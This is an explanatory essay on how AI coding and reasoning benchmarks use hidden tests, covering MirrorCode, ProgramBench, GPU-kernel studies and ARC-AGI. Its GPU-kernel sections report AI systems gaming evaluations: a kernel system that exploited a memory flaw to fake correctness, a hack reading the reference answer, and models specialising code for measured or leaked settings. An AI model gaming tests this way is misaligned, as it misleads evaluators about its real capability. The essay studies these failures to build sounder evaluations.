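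Epoch's main example is gotree, which has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rewrote it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of gotree's 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a little-used command for changing date annotations. Epoch describes the task as solved on its main page but acknowledges in a note that, strictly, it was not.

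This looser use of "solved" may explain why reports differ on the largest programs. Clark quotes Epoch saying that models reimplemented large targets, including pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks. Both could be right if the best version of pkl, like the best version of gotree, fell just short of 100%.

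Requiring a perfect score also makes targets with more tests harder to solve. If a program has a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it has about a 14% chance of passing all 2,001. With 100 tests, the chance would be about 90%. These figures are only a guide, because one bug can affect many tests and so real failures tend to cluster. As gotree shows, a program can fail the strict standard and still be useful to almost anyone who wants it.

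The current leaderboard uses a different set-up from the June study. Epoch now runs only the 15 medium and large targets, generally in Go and in Ada, a language with much less public code. Each model makes three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with a budget of 10 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes) and seven days per attempt. The June study used all 25 targets and up to six languages, with a budget of 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the large targets. It had no time limit, and one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Removing the easy targets should lower scores, while the larger token budget should raise them, so the difference between a June score and a leaderboard score does not show how much models have improved.

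A comment on *The Epoch Brief* objects that most of the targets are collections of separate, standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time. If true, this matters because most of SpecBench's gaps came from features that worked alone but not together. A model with that weakness might still do well on a tool like gotree if the tool's 40 commands are largely independent. The objection is weaker for MirrorCode's interpreters, because programs can combine a language's features freely.

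### Programs that the model may have read before

Hidden tests cannot show whether a model worked out how to write a program or remembered its code. MirrorCode's targets are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. A model that had memorised all of gotree's code could reproduce it, and the copy would pass the hidden tests as easily as the visible ones. Unlike a table of stored answers, memorised code gives the right output even for inputs that nobody has tried. Passing the hidden tests therefore shows that the program works, but it may be weak evidence of how the model would do on a program it had never seen.

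Epoch therefore screened the targets for evidence that models had memorised them. Agents reimplemented several programs for which the screen found no such evidence, and failed to reimplement programs for which it did. Epoch concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, although it may have contributed to them.

The successes on programs that passed the screen are the more useful part of this evidence. If models could solve a target only by remembering it, they should have failed on all of these programs, unless the screen missed something. It could have, because a screen detects only the kinds of memory it tests for. A model that cannot recite a program's code may still remember how the code is organised, or why one command behaves oddly, from the code itself or from discussions of it.

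The failures on memorised programs are weaker evidence of how much memory helps. Well-known programs are more likely to be in a model's memory, but they may also be bigger and harder to write. Suppose that, without help from memory, agents would solve 80% of small, obscure programs and 10% of large, famous ones, and that memory raises the second figure to 30%. Agents would still do much worse on the memorised programs, even though memory had tripled their success there. To measure the effect of memory, Epoch would need to compare programs of similar difficulty that the model remembers to different degrees.

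Whether memorisation matters depends on what a user wants. Someone who needs an old open-source tool rewritten in another language loses nothing if the model remembers the original. A company with an in-house program that has never been public needs a model that can rewrite it without such memory. Epoch expects the capabilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to unseen code, but this is a judgement, not a benchmark result.

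Epoch has published 22 of the 25 targets and kept three private. A published target's tests can end up in training data, and developers can practise on it. Keeping a target private avoids both problems, but the program's code may still be in a model's training data, because Epoch describes MirrorCode's tasks in general as rewriting open-source programs. Three programs are also too few to reveal a modest difference between public and private scores, and only two of them are on the leaderboard.

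Asking for the program in Ada also prevents a model that has memorised gotree's Go code line by line from reproducing it directly. The model can still translate the code, and the translation will keep the original design. A pass in Ada therefore rules out direct copying but not help from memory.

Yang and colleagues tried something similar in ProgramBench, where agents normally choose their own language. When the researchers required a different language from the original program's, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, those of three GPT models rose by 4.2% each, and those of the other models hardly changed. The Claude models' scores would be expected to fall if they had been relying on remembered code, but the new language may also have suited them less well. The GPT models' gains suggest that the choice of language itself affects scores. Yang and colleagues think models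 may be poor judges of which language suits them. Under the new rule, the share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%.

ProgramBench offers some further evidence against wholesale copying. Among programs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the typical AI version had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the typical original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The AI versions also had far fewer functions. A model reciting the source code would have produced a program structured more like the original, though the models tested could still have remembered particular algorithms or rules.

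### Why matching outputs cannot prove equivalence

Even if memory played no part, a perfect score would not establish that two programs are equivalent. No general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. For any program P, one can write a program Q that accepts a whole number n, runs P for n steps, and prints 1 if P has finished by then and 0 if not. Q is equivalent to a program that always prints 0 exactly when P never finishes. So a procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could also decide whether each program ever finishes. A result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 rules this out.

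If P finishes at step one billion, Q and Z agree on every number below a billion. An evaluator who tests only those numbers will not detect that the two programs differ.

An evaluator can still prove that two particular programs are equivalent, or try every input if there are few enough. Neither is practical for most of the software in MirrorCode, so the evaluator has to test a sample of inputs, which can easily miss a rare case. For example, the calendar command on many Unix systems prints the 2nd followed by the 14th for September 1752, when Britain changed to the Gregorian calendar. A new version that printed all 30 days for that month, but was right about every other month up to the year 9999, would be wrong on one input in 119,988. Two thousand random tests would catch the error less than 2% of the time.

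An evaluator who can read the original source code has a better chance of finding a special case like this, because it usually has its own lines of code. In ProgramBench, an agent reads the source code and writes tests, measures which lines of the original program they run, and writes more tests to reach the others. In a sample of 100 projects, these tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Coverage was much lower for some programs, including FFmpeg, which processes audio and video (46.7%), and Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code (13%). A new version of Doxygen could pass every test without reproducing what the other 87% of the lines do. Even a line that runs in a test may fail on other values. For example, a division fails when the divisor is zero.

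MirrorCode's inputs come from the original programs' test suites, real-world data and generation with the help of language models. They are not a random sample of what users type, so the 3/n rule applies only loosely, and only to the hidden tests. If gotree has the average share of hidden tests, it has about 680, and passing them all would put the failure rate below about 0.4% for inputs of the same kind. That would be a good result for a replacement tool, but it would give almost no information about a command that only one test covers.

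A good program can also fail an exact-match test, for example because it words an error message more clearly than the original. A program that matches every output can still be a poor replacement. Yang and colleagues note that their tests do not measure speed or memory use, so a version many times slower than the original could pass them all.

### ProgramBench, where the agent sees no tests

ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, has 200 targets, including the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter. As in MirrorCode, the agent gets documentation and a program it can run but not read. The main difference is that every test is hidden.

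| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests visible to the agent | About 66% on average | None |
| Programming language | Set for each task | The agent's choice |
| Limits on each attempt | 1 billion tokens on most targets, no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

None of the nine models solved any ProgramBench task. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The agents had no visible tests, so these failures can't come from fitting programs to them. The failures are good evidence that an agent can fall well short on hidden tests simply because it did not reproduce enough of the program.

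Opus 4.7 did far better on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench, and the visible tests are only one possible reason. It spent an average of $3.81 on a ProgramBench task, against $251 on MirrorCode's gotree task. ProgramBench's limits did not stop it, since agents across all nine models chose to submit in 98.1% of runs. Visible tests let an agent see that it has more to do. Without them, ProgramBench's agents had to think of their own comparisons with the original program, and many seem to have stopped too soon. The target programs also differ, and some of ProgramBench's run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Giving ProgramBench's agents some of the tests and changing nothing else would show how much the visible tests matter.

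A score of zero could also mean that the tasks are impossible. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, argue that near-zero scores on such benchmarks are weak evidence about ability unless an honest solution could pass. Yang and colleagues looked for tests that used commands or options missing from the documentation and found none. In any case, the agent can run the original program to learn the expected output.

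In E2E-SWE, also from Meta, agents build a whole program from a written specification, again with every test hidden. The 13 models tested solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of its 186 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved nothing on ProgramBench, solved 22.6%. So hiding all the tests does not by itself stop models from solving tasks. But E2E-SWE typically has 38 tests per task, while ProgramBench has 770, and on both a program must pass every test. A program that passes each test independently with probability 0.995 would pass all 38 tests about 83% of the time and all 770 about 2% of the time.

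## GPU kernels tuned to the settings they were scored on

MirrorCode and ProgramBench check whether a program gives the right output. A GPU kernel must also give the right output, but the goal in writing one is speed. This makes held-out tests harder to design, because a kernel can be correct for every input but fast only at the few input sizes at which it was timed.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once, and most large AI models run on GPUs. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip and usually performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA and for Apple's in Metal. An AI model uses the same kernels many times, so a faster kernel saves time and electricity on every call.

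### Why speed depends on size

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, works through the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100. The multiplication takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, which need at least 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. Moving about 96 megabytes to and from the chip's main memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so the slower one sets the minimum time. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong with the kernel or the timing.

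Whether arithmetic or memory limits the speed of a matrix multiplication depends on the size of the matrices. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ operations and moves 6N² bytes, if each number takes up two bytes. As N shrinks, the arithmetic time falls faster than the memory time, and on the H100's figures memory becomes the limit when N is below about 890. At N = 256 both times are well under a microsecond, and the fixed time needed to start the kernel can exceed them. A trick that saves arithmetic therefore helps mainly with large matrices. Programmers often write separate routines for different sizes for this reason, so code that checks the size is not in itself a sign of cheating.

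### The AI CUDA Engineer

Some early claims about AI-written kernels failed for the simpler reason that the test did not always check the answer. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and improve CUDA kernels. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. Outsiders could not confirm these figures. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had sometimes escaped the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the code that scored the kernels.

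The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a hack of this general type in which the kernel does nothing. The evaluation code reads the kernel's output from memory where the reference version has just left the correct answer, so the kernel appears both correct and extremely fast.

Sakana AI's researchers returned to the problem in September 2025 with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the Stanford lab's collection of kernel-writing problems. The average speed-up was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when they left out tasks with exploitable flaws. On some of the flawed tasks, kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50× to 120×.

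A held-out input would not expose every kernel that exploits a flawed task. METR found that one KernelBench task, which computes the mean of a softmax output, has an answer that never changes. Softmax turns a list of n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A kernel that returns 1/n without reading the list is correct for every input, so the only remedy is to replace or repair the task.

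Lange and colleagues also timed their kernels on input sizes that the system had not used while tuning them. KernelBench could not do this because it tests each task at a single size. The speed-ups shrank at the new sizes for two simple operations but held up for a more complex block from ResNet, an image-recognition network. These kernels did real computation, but some were fast only near the size used for tuning.

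### One hidden setting for each of 22 tasks

*Gaming Without an Attacker*, published in August 2026 by Víctor Gallego of Komorebi AI Technologies, examines this kind of overfitting in more detail. Its 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, use Apple's Metal language. Each task comes with a working starter kernel, usually three visible settings, and one held-out setting. A setting might be the input size or the prime number used in a cryptographic calculation. The kernel receives the setting only when it runs, and the instructions require it to work for other values too.

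For each task, a language model tries to improve the starter kernel over 10 to 15 rounds. In each round it receives the instructions, the best kernel so far and the latest results, and writes a new version. An evaluation program runs this version at the visible settings and measures its speed at each as a fraction of the fastest speed the chip could reach. If these fractions are f₁, f₂ and f₃, the score is their geometric mean, (f₁f₂f₃)^(1/3), or zero if any result is wrong. The new version replaces the current best only if its score is higher. After the search ends, the program scores the final kernel once at the held-out setting, so the model gets no feedback from that test.

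Gallego used Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and did not ask any of them to cheat. Of 65 completed runs, 53 ended with a kernel at least 5% faster than the starter at the visible settings. In 16 of those 53 runs (30%), the kernel either gave a wrong result at the held-out setting or was less than 5% faster than the starter there. Gallego also proves limits on how far repeated scoring can inflate a visible score.

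An AI auditor classified the failures under Gallego's supervision, together with some passes that looked suspicious. The table gives one example of each type.

| Type | Cases | Example | Visible speed-up | Held-out speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the measured setting | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong result in code that never ran during the search | 2 | Lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | Wrong result |
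| Strategy fitted to the visible data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26× | 1.00× |
| Branch for a disclosed held-out setting | 4, all passed | Kyber transform, GPT-5.5 | 3.92× | 4.08× |

### How the kernels lost their gains

The sumcheck task, a step in some cryptographic proofs, multiplies matching entries from d tables of numbers and adds up the products. All the visible settings had d = 2, while the held-out setting had d = 3 and a different prime. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added code that runs only when d = 2, with the multiplications arranged by hand, and its reply called this "the benchmark case". The kernel then ran 8.14 times as fast as the starter at the visible settings. With d = 3, it used general code that the feedback had given the model no reason to improve, and it ran 10% slower than the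 starter.

A kernel can lose speed in this way without containing a branch. In a binary arithmetic task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use a small table of stored values. At the visible settings, each thread (one of the chip's parallel workers) used the routine three times, and the kernel was 2.10 times as fast as the starter. At the held-out setting, each thread used it 15 times. The tables no longer fitted in the chip's fastest storage, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the starter's speed. The model never mentioned the held-out mode in its reasoning. Gallego counts this as implicit fingerprinting, but an honest programmer who timed the routine only at the visible settings could easily have made the same choice.

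Gemini's failure on the lookup task also looks more like a bug than an attempt to game the score. The task calculates remainders after division by a prime, and Gemini wrote separate code for each of two primes. The visible settings used only one of them, so the code for the other never ran during the search. That code contained a constant of about nine billion that was wrong by five, and the feedback could not reveal the error. GPT-5.5 got the same constant right, and its kernel kept most of its gain, with a speed-up of 46.0× on the visible settings and 27.2× on the held-out ones.

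The other kernel with wrong results is closer to the lookup table in the February example. Opus 4.7 wrote versions of a statistical simulation for the visible settings of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and used the 32-dimension version for any other number. The kernel was 10.6 times as fast as the starter at the visible settings, but gave wrong results at the held-out setting of 24 dimensions.

In the bucket task, a kernel sorts points on a curve into thousands of buckets and adds up the points in each one. The task has no special values for a kernel to detect. The visible data spread the points evenly, but the held-out data put about 38% of them in a single bucket. Gemini's kernel assigned one worker to each bucket, which is efficient when every worker has about the same amount to do. On the held-out data, one worker had a long queue while the others finished early, and the speed-up fell from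 6.87× to 1.02×. Opus 4.7's kernel organised the work differently but also relied on even data, and its speed-up fell from 8.36× to 1.18×.

The scoring formula can encourage a similar mistake. In a simulation of magnetism, Opus 4.7's kernel ran at 0.96 times the starter's speed on both of the larger visible grids. It still won with an overall score of 1.13×, the geometric mean of its speedups on the three visible grids, which implies that it ran at about 1.57× on the smallest. On the held-out grid, which was between the two larger grids in size, it ran at 0.94×.

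Hardware limits cause the benign failures. On the wave simulation, Opus 4.7 achieved a genuine 1.26× speed-up at the visible sizes. At the held-out size, the starter kernel already ran at 97% of the fastest speed possible on the chip. Even a perfect kernel would have been only about 1.03 times as fast (1/0.97), below the 1.05× needed to pass.

### What the 30% figure leaves out

Removing the two benign failures leaves 14 of 53, or 26%. Adding the four kernels that passed with the help of a disclosed setting gives 18 of 53, or 34%. The two corrections partly cancel, so 30% is close to both figures, but it doesn't measure gaming because it includes a kernel that had no chance of passing and leaves out one with a branch for the setting that was supposed to be hidden.

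A kernel can also pass after losing much of its speed-up, because it only has to be 5% faster than the starter at the held-out setting, however much faster it was at the visible ones. Opus 4.7's kernel for the lookup task passed even though its speed-up fell from 44.0× to 4.80×, and its kernel for the bucket task passed at 1.18×. But many of the 37 passes are convincing. In one, Opus 4.7 sped up a calculation by 2.70× on one elliptic curve and 2.71× on a different curve, with no code specific to either.

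A failure to transfer may not matter to a particular user. Suppose someone spends a share s of the starter kernel's running time on sumchecks with d = 2 and the rest on the held-out case. Opus 4.7's kernel would take s/8.14 + (1 − s)/0.90 of the original time, so it saves time whenever s is above about 0.11. The failure only counts against the claim that the model found a generally faster method, which the held-out setting was there to test.

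Gallego therefore recommends that evaluators report the cause of each failure as well as the failure rate. This takes little extra work when there are only 16 failures, but the classification depends on someone's judgement of the code, as it does in EvilGenie's reviews.

### Removing the leaked settings

The instructions for three of the cryptographic tasks mistakenly disclosed the held-out setting. One was the Kyber transform, which uses arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed number called the modulus. The visible settings all used a modulus of 3329, but the instructions named 8380417 as the other possible value. GPT-5.5 wrote a fast routine for each value. Its held-out speed-up of 4.08× is real for anyone who needs only those two values, but it is weak evidence of how the kernel would perform with a third.

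To test the effect of such leaks, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original instructions and once with the held-out setting removed from them. With the original instructions, four of the nine final kernels contained a branch specifically for the held-out setting. In those four cases, the same model wrote no such branch for the same task when the setting was removed.

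The overall pass rate was seven of nine with the leak and eight of nine after it was removed. In a task on Keccak, a method for producing digital fingerprints of data, the held-out setting uses the same core calculation as the visible ones. Kernels with no special branch were still more than ten times as fast as the starter on the held-out setting, so the models did not need the shortcut that the leaked setting had offered. The Kyber transform, whose held-out results are below, is the only one of the three tasks in which any kernel failed.

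| Model | Setting disclosed | Setting removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Wrong result | 2.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54× | 2.17× |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31× | 0.68× |

Of the three models, only GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for the disclosed modulus, and Gallego argues that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise. That is plausible, but the leak does not explain why the other two models went from failing to passing when they had less information. Each cell is a single run, so changes of this size may be run-to-run variation. The experiment is good evidence that models use a held-out setting when told it, but weak evidence about how much this raises their scores.

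Keeping the held-out setting secret makes for a weaker test if the model can guess it. In a task on digital signatures, the held-out setting was an output of 32 bytes. GPT-5.5 wrote code for that width even after Gallego had removed it from the instructions, probably because 32 bytes is a standard size. The model had tuned its code for the other widths too, so the held-out speed-up of 20.79× was a real improvement. But a model that had tuned only the standard widths would also have passed.

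### Settings that a model cannot list in advance

The possible values of the modulus and the output width can both be listed in advance. Published standards for calculations like the Kyber transform use only a handful of moduli, including 3329, 8380417 and 12289, so a kernel with a branch for each can handle whichever one the evaluator picks.

Input size can be much harder to guess. In Gallego's example, the size is drawn from about 100,000 values. If all are equally likely, a kernel with special code for 50 sizes has a one in 2,000 chance of including the right one. But the evaluator has to avoid obvious choices such as 1,024 and 2,048, because programmers often use powers of two and a model is likely to prepare for them. In the magnetism simulation, GPT-5.5 had written branches for widths of 256, 1,024 and 2,048. On the held-out grid, which had a width of 1,536, its kernel ran at 0.88 times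 the starter's speed.

Some of the most useful held-out settings changed the data or the workload rather than a named value. Uneven data in the bucket task exposed a poor strategy, and heavier use of a shared routine exposed the 0.34× slowdown. A model can't prepare for these changes by adding a branch for each value on a list. It would have to reason about how the kernel behaves when the work changes, which is closer to the ability the test is meant to measure.

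A setting with only a few possible values is still worth testing. The lookup task had only two primes, and testing the held-out one exposed Gemini's faulty constant. A failure shows that the kernel does not work well at that setting, even if the setting was easy to guess, but a pass is then hard to interpret. Unpredictable values have a weakness too, because a kernel can use one method for all sizes below 1,000 and another for the rest. Such a rule covers thousands of values without naming any of them, and it may be good engineering or a poor guess based on three measurements.

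Checking only the correctness of held-out results would have put the failure rate at 4% instead of 30%, because only two of the 16 failing kernels gave wrong answers. All nine kernels in the largest group gave correct results at the held-out setting, but eight of them were slower than the starter. If the claim is that a kernel is faster, the held-out test has to measure its speed.

Gallego also recommends searching the code for branches that test particular settings. This takes little effort and finds most of the obvious cases, but it misses the overloaded routine and the wrong constant. Stricter instructions did not help much. The sumcheck instructions prohibited fixing the settings in advance, and Opus 4.7's kernel met this requirement by reading d at run time and then branching on it.

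### How much weight the study can bear

The study has one author and covers kernels on one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, with one run of each model on each task and one held-out setting per task. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%, but the models worked on the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is greater. The study is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen, and Gallego presents it that way.

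Three repeat runs with Opus 4.7 show that the same task can produce a different failure, or none, on another attempt. On the digital-signature task, the gain appeared again in full. On sumcheck, the model found a different way to specialise, without a branch on d, and the kernel was again about 10% slower than the starter at the held-out setting. On the binary arithmetic task, the model found no improvement, so this example would not have counted among the 53 wins.

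The classification is also uncertain. The auditor, Claude Fable 5, is from the same model family as Claude Opus 4.7, although it had to cite specific code or measurements for every verdict. A second AI grader, which did not see the first verdicts, chose the same category for 15 of the 21 kernels and agreed on whether the kernel was gamed or benign for 18.

### Kernels that work alone and fail together

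Gallego's tests change the setting of a single kernel, but in real use kernels also depend on one another. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in May 2026 and since revised, tests what happens when an AI agent has also written the components. Its 384 tasks come from 47 real AI models and range from single operations to complete models. Kernels for larger parts of a model, such as a whole layer, call the kernels for smaller parts. The researchers compared each agent's kernels with those in production software, a harder standard than a starter kernel.

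Five agents wrote kernels for whole layers and similar blocks, built on standard components. Together they produced 71 that were correct and at least as fast as the production versions. The researchers then replaced the standard components with winning kernels written by the same agent. Each replacement had passed its own tests, but 26 of the 71 larger kernels (37%) now failed the correctness check, including 13 of Codex's 18.

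These failures don't require gaming. A kernel passes the check if at least 99% of the numbers in its output are close enough to the correct ones, so several small errors, each acceptable alone, may add up to a failure. As in SpecBench's tests of combined features, parts that work separately do not always work together.

When the agents wrote the larger kernels with their own components already in place, they produced 80 correct winners, compared with the 45 that survived the swap. This suggests that the agents could make the parts fit when they could test the combination. But 80 is also more than the original 71, so some of the improvement probably came from having another attempt.

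Oliaro and colleagues then ran the kernels inside complete AI models. Four of the five agents averaged speed-ups of 1.6× to 6.6× on individual kernels, but no agent averaged more than 1.25× on the complete models. Much of this drop would happen even with perfect kernels. If a kernel takes up 20% of a model's running time and becomes 6.6 times as fast, the whole model runs only 1/(0.8 + 0.2/6.6), or about 1.20, times as fast, so a small gain for the whole model is not evidence that the kernel was overfitted.

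The kernels that broke are better evidence. The researchers tried 110 times to put all of an agent's relevant winning kernels into a model, and only 22 of those attempts ran correctly without changes. Most of the faults they could identify were conflicts with the software that prepares the model to run, or crashes on input sizes that the separate tests had not included.

These agents can still write very good kernels. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report a first, a second and a third place in a contest with 245 submissions. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, wrote every line of the kernels. KDA, another system that won prizes at the contest, came first in the FastKernels ranking for complete models. But its full set of winning kernels, which were written separately, ran correctly in only four of the 11 test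 models, and the researchers had to remove faulty kernels to get the other models working. Claude Code uses the same Claude model as KDA without the planning and review steps. It matched or beat KDA on separate kernels, but its full set worked in only two of the 11 models, so a developer who chose by the separate scores would have picked the less reliable system.

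## ARC-AGI: unseen puzzles of a familiar kind

The kernel study withheld only one setting of each task from the model, but the ARC-AGI evaluators hide the tasks themselves. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up skills that nobody designed or trained it for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, now maintains the series and runs a yearly competition.

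### The puzzles and who may see them

Each puzzle is a set of small coloured grids. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*, the solver usually gets about three demonstrations, each pairing an input grid with an output grid. It then gets one or more test inputs and has two attempts at producing the output for each. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and language models receive as digits.

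In a made-up puzzle of this type, the first input is a black grid with one green cell in the top-left corner and two blocks elsewhere, a red one of two cells and a blue one of five. In the output, the blue block has turned green and everything else is black. The second input has a yellow cell in the corner and blocks of three and four cells, and its output contains only the four-cell block, in yellow. The test input has an orange corner cell and blocks of two, four and six cells. The answer is the six-cell block in orange, because the rule is to keep the largest block and give it the corner cell's colour.

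A table of answers to every published puzzle would not help with the next puzzle, which will follow a different rule. Each puzzle is its own small probe family. Chollet and Knoop's team intended that nobody should be able to prepare for any of the tasks in advance. The puzzles require only what children usually know by age four, such as that objects hold together, how to count a few things, and the difference between inside and outside.

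ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, has 400 public training puzzles, which introduce the format and this basic knowledge. Another 120 puzzles are semi-private and 120 are private. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to score commercial models. This scoring sends the puzzles to the companies' servers, so ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep them, but accepts that some may leak over time. The private set decides the competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to it. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people without special training, so a model's failures do not come from impossible tasks.

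### From 3% to over 90%

ARC Prize's verified scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. About halfway through this period, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this newer Anthropic model scored 90.4% on the semi-private set, so more than one company had passed 90% by July. In September, OpenAI's own table listed GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%.

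The competition winners scored much lower but spent much less. The best of 1,455 teams in 2025, NVARC, solved 24% of the private puzzles at about $0.20 each. The company Poetiq raised the score of a commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro, from 31% to 54% with software that made the model refine its answers. This increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

Chollet and colleagues consider such refinement loops the main development of 2025. In a typical loop, a system writes a candidate rule as a program, runs it on the demonstrations and revises it until it reproduces all of them. The demonstrations serve as visible tests, and the test input serves as a held-out test, which a program that only stored the demonstrations' outputs would fail. So the high scores did not come from lookup tables, at least if the hidden puzzles stayed hidden.

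### Preparing for the kind of puzzle

A developer can prepare for the hidden puzzles without seeing them by training a model on thousands of similar ones. Suppose that every puzzle combined two ideas from a list of 200, such as "keep the largest block" and "copy the corner's colour". That would give 19,900 possible pairs. A program could generate several puzzles for each pair, so a model could train on the rule behind every hidden puzzle without seeing any of those puzzles. Three ideas per puzzle would give about 1.3 million combinations, which is a lot for a person to write but not for a computer. The enumerable axes in GPU kernels pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

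Chollet and colleagues raise this objection against their own benchmarks. They built ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 to resist memorisation of individual items, and the private sets do resist it. But they now think a model can overfit without seeing the private puzzles, if those puzzles are too similar to the public ones and the model has trained on a lot of public data. They believe this is happening with both benchmarks, though they can't tell whether developers intend it.

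ARC Prize's evidence comes from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The testing software sent the puzzles as grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's displays use for those digits. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material, and it's hard to think of another explanation.

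It is much less clear that this raised the score. ARC Prize published the public puzzles for people to use, so a model that knows the colour code may have seen only those. A model also cannot work out a new puzzle's rule just from knowing that 3 is green. ARC Prize believes that familiarity helps models but says it does not know how much.

Two of the 2025 prize winners differed greatly in how much they trained beforehand. NVARC, the 24% entry, trained on large amounts of artificially generated puzzle data. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts with random settings for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, so it can't have learned anything from earlier ones, although its designers knew the format. It scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 and at least 20% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. These results show that a system can solve some of the puzzles with no prior practice. The 20-point difference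 on ARC-AGI-2 does not measure the value of preparation, because CompressARC is a tiny network and the two systems have little else in common.

The natural reply to the objection is that learning a kind of task is itself an ability. Someone who has done a thousand crosswords is better at the next one, and we count that as skill. A solver who has practised on ARC puzzles still has to work out which rule a new one follows. Chollet and colleagues partly agree. They say that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, and that this is genuine progress.

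The reply seems right, and a score of 90% on hidden puzzles is good evidence that a model can solve new puzzles of this kind. But Chollet wanted the benchmark to measure how well a system learns a kind of task that nobody has prepared it for, and a model could also score 90% after a great deal of practice on similar puzzles.

ARC Prize's routine check for overfitting can't distinguish these cases. ARC Prize verifies an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2 only if its public and semi-private scores are within three percentage points of each other. A system that had stored the public puzzles would do much better on those and fail the check. Training on puzzles of the same kind raises both scores together, so a heavily prepared system would pass.

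A simple way to test whether a model depends on the familiar format would be to swap the ten digits at random throughout each puzzle, or replace them with letters. The rule would stay the same, so a lower score would mean the model had relied on how ARC puzzles usually look. To detect deeper preparation, an evaluator needs a different kind of task that uses the same basic ideas, and has to test models before anyone can practise on it. The best experiment would take two copies of one model, train only one of them on ARC-like puzzles, and test both on ARC-AGI and the new task. If training improved only the ARC-AGI score, the model would have learned little beyond the puzzles, whereas gains on both would mean it had learned something more general. Only someone able to train such models could run this experiment.

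### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize changed the kind of task with ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games on a grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In one public game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to try moves, notice which objects are dangerous, work out what finishes the level, and plan a route. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

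The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without instructions, while the best AI model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. In April, a revised version of ARC Prize's own paper gave the best score at release as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

These percentages are not shares of games solved. At release, the score for each level was

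(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, and later levels counted for more. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needed ten times as many actions as that player would get 1% for a level it had completed. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester would score about 48% by this measure. The scoring does not explain away the models' results, though. ARC Prize planned to limit agents to five times the human count, and under that limit any completed level earns at least 4%. An average of 0.50% would then mean that the models completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight.

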